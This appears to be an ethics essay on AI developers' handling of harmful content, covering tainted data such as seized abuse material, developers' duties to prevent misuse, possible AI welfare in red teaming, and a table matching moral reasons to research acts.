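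Libraries can also limit access to a work without destroying it. Many medical libraries held Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas, whose drawings may show victims of the Nazis, when the University of Vienna wrote to them in 1997 about the atlas's history. *Body of evidence* describes one library that moved its copies from general circulation to a historical collection, and whose staff later saw a use for them in teaching ethics.

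The CSAM-specialised adaptors used to test Gaussian probing are a close parallel in AI, because they already existed and harmless adaptors couldn't have shown whether the method worked. Using the CSAM adaptors fits Caplan's condition fairly well, provided the authorised bodies keep them secure.

The comparison with Dachau has limits. An abuse image shows the victim's face, unlike a table of body temperatures, so each viewing can wrong the victim again. People who make abuse images can also respond to new demand, which the Dachau experimenters no longer can. Researchers who study what police have seized don't create that demand, but they would if they paid for material or asked for it. The argument for using tainted data depends on the harm having already happened, so it doesn't help to justify generating new abuse material.

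### Responsibility for looking away

Avoiding harmful content can seem like a way to avoid responsibility for harm. Gardner begins with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can refuse to take part in it. The opposing argument is that someone who chose not to prevent a harm they could have prevented can't claim to have had nothing to do with it. Jonathan Bennett called it a muddle to confuse not taking part in a harm with having nothing to do with it.

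Without limits, that argument would make everyone responsible for nearly everything. Gardner has some sympathy with it because he thinks preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, but he points out that people are usually much better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. Whether failing to step in makes someone an accomplice depends partly on what they know, how close they are to the wrongdoer and how much they would have to sacrifice. A linguist who decides not to study hate speech because she finds it upsetting has not contributed to anyone's abuse.

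A developer's failure to prevent harm seems most like contributing to it when the developer created the danger. In an example from Nathan Hanna, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If she can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, but not both, it seems that she must give the warning. Similarly, a company that releases an image generator and then learns that people are using it to make fake nude images of their classmates has a stronger duty to fix that model than to fund good causes elsewhere.

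Hanna's example also shows a limit to that duty. Suppose the woman can deliver her warning only by driving over an unconscious man who is blocking the road. Driving over him seems wrong even if five people are about to drink the tea. A developer's duty to repair its own product therefore doesn't permit every test. For example, it wouldn't justify making sexual pictures of a real woman without her consent to find out whether a safeguard works.

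Motive may also matter. Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone on the track, but lets it run because it is taking him where he wants to go. Quinn counts this as killing, because the passenger is using the train's motion for his own purpose. On this view, a company that knows a feature is hurting people and leaves it on because it attracts customers is doing harm, not merely allowing it.

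Expectations can also make a failure to act count as contributing to harm. Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled, because everyone was relying on him. Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms that society hasn't settled yet. If regulators and customers come to expect every developer to search its training data for known abuse images, skipping the search will look more like causing the resulting harm than it does now.

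Not knowing is a weaker excuse when a developer could easily find out. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* finds that when people know about a wrong and say nothing, their silence is hard to describe as either causing the wrong or joining in. A developer who never looks has no known wrong to keep silent about, but a company that holds billions of scraped images and could compare them with a list of known abuse images has chosen its ignorance. Ignorance is a much better excuse where the law forbids the test that would reveal the problem, although the company could still ask an authorised body to help.

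### Could the work wrong the model?

A minority of researchers worry about harm to the AI systems themselves. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that AI systems may soon have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them, and that some training and some restrictions on their behaviour could harm them. The paper finds that preventing such harm is partly in tension with keeping AI safe. Red teaming raises a similar worry, since testers sometimes push a model until it produces apologies or pleas to stop.

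Distressed output from a model is weak evidence of suffering. Models learn from human writing, which contains many people in distress, so a model could produce a convincing plea without feeling anything. But if a model could suffer, automated testing might repeat the harm millions of times, and H would have to include it. Some precautions take almost no effort, such as ending a test once it has found the failure and not provoking distress for entertainment. Uncertainty about whether models can suffer supports those precautions, but it is a poor reason to release a model without testing it.

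### Which acts each reason reaches

The moral reasons apply to different acts, so a project can be acceptable in one part and objectionable in another.

| Moral reason | Where it applies most | Where it has little force |
|---|---|---|
| Doing harm is harder to justify | Labelling that injures people, generating pictures of real people | Auditing by software |
| Complicity in misuse | Publishing, training a model that others can download | Labelling, auditing, generating text that stays private |
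| Lack of consent | Training on or publishing images of real people, generating their likenesses | Auditing to remove those images, generating text about invented people |
| Unfair burdens | Reading and labelling | Work that software can do |
| Wronging the model | Generating distressed output, some kinds of training | Reading, auditing |
| Responsibility for looking away | Supports auditing one's own data and testing one's own models | Gives little support to publishing harmful examples |

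Someone can therefore believe that generating child abuse imagery is always wrong and still support searching LAION-5B for it, because the search created no new images. The people who had to confirm the matches would have had a much stronger complaint if someone had made new images for them to check.
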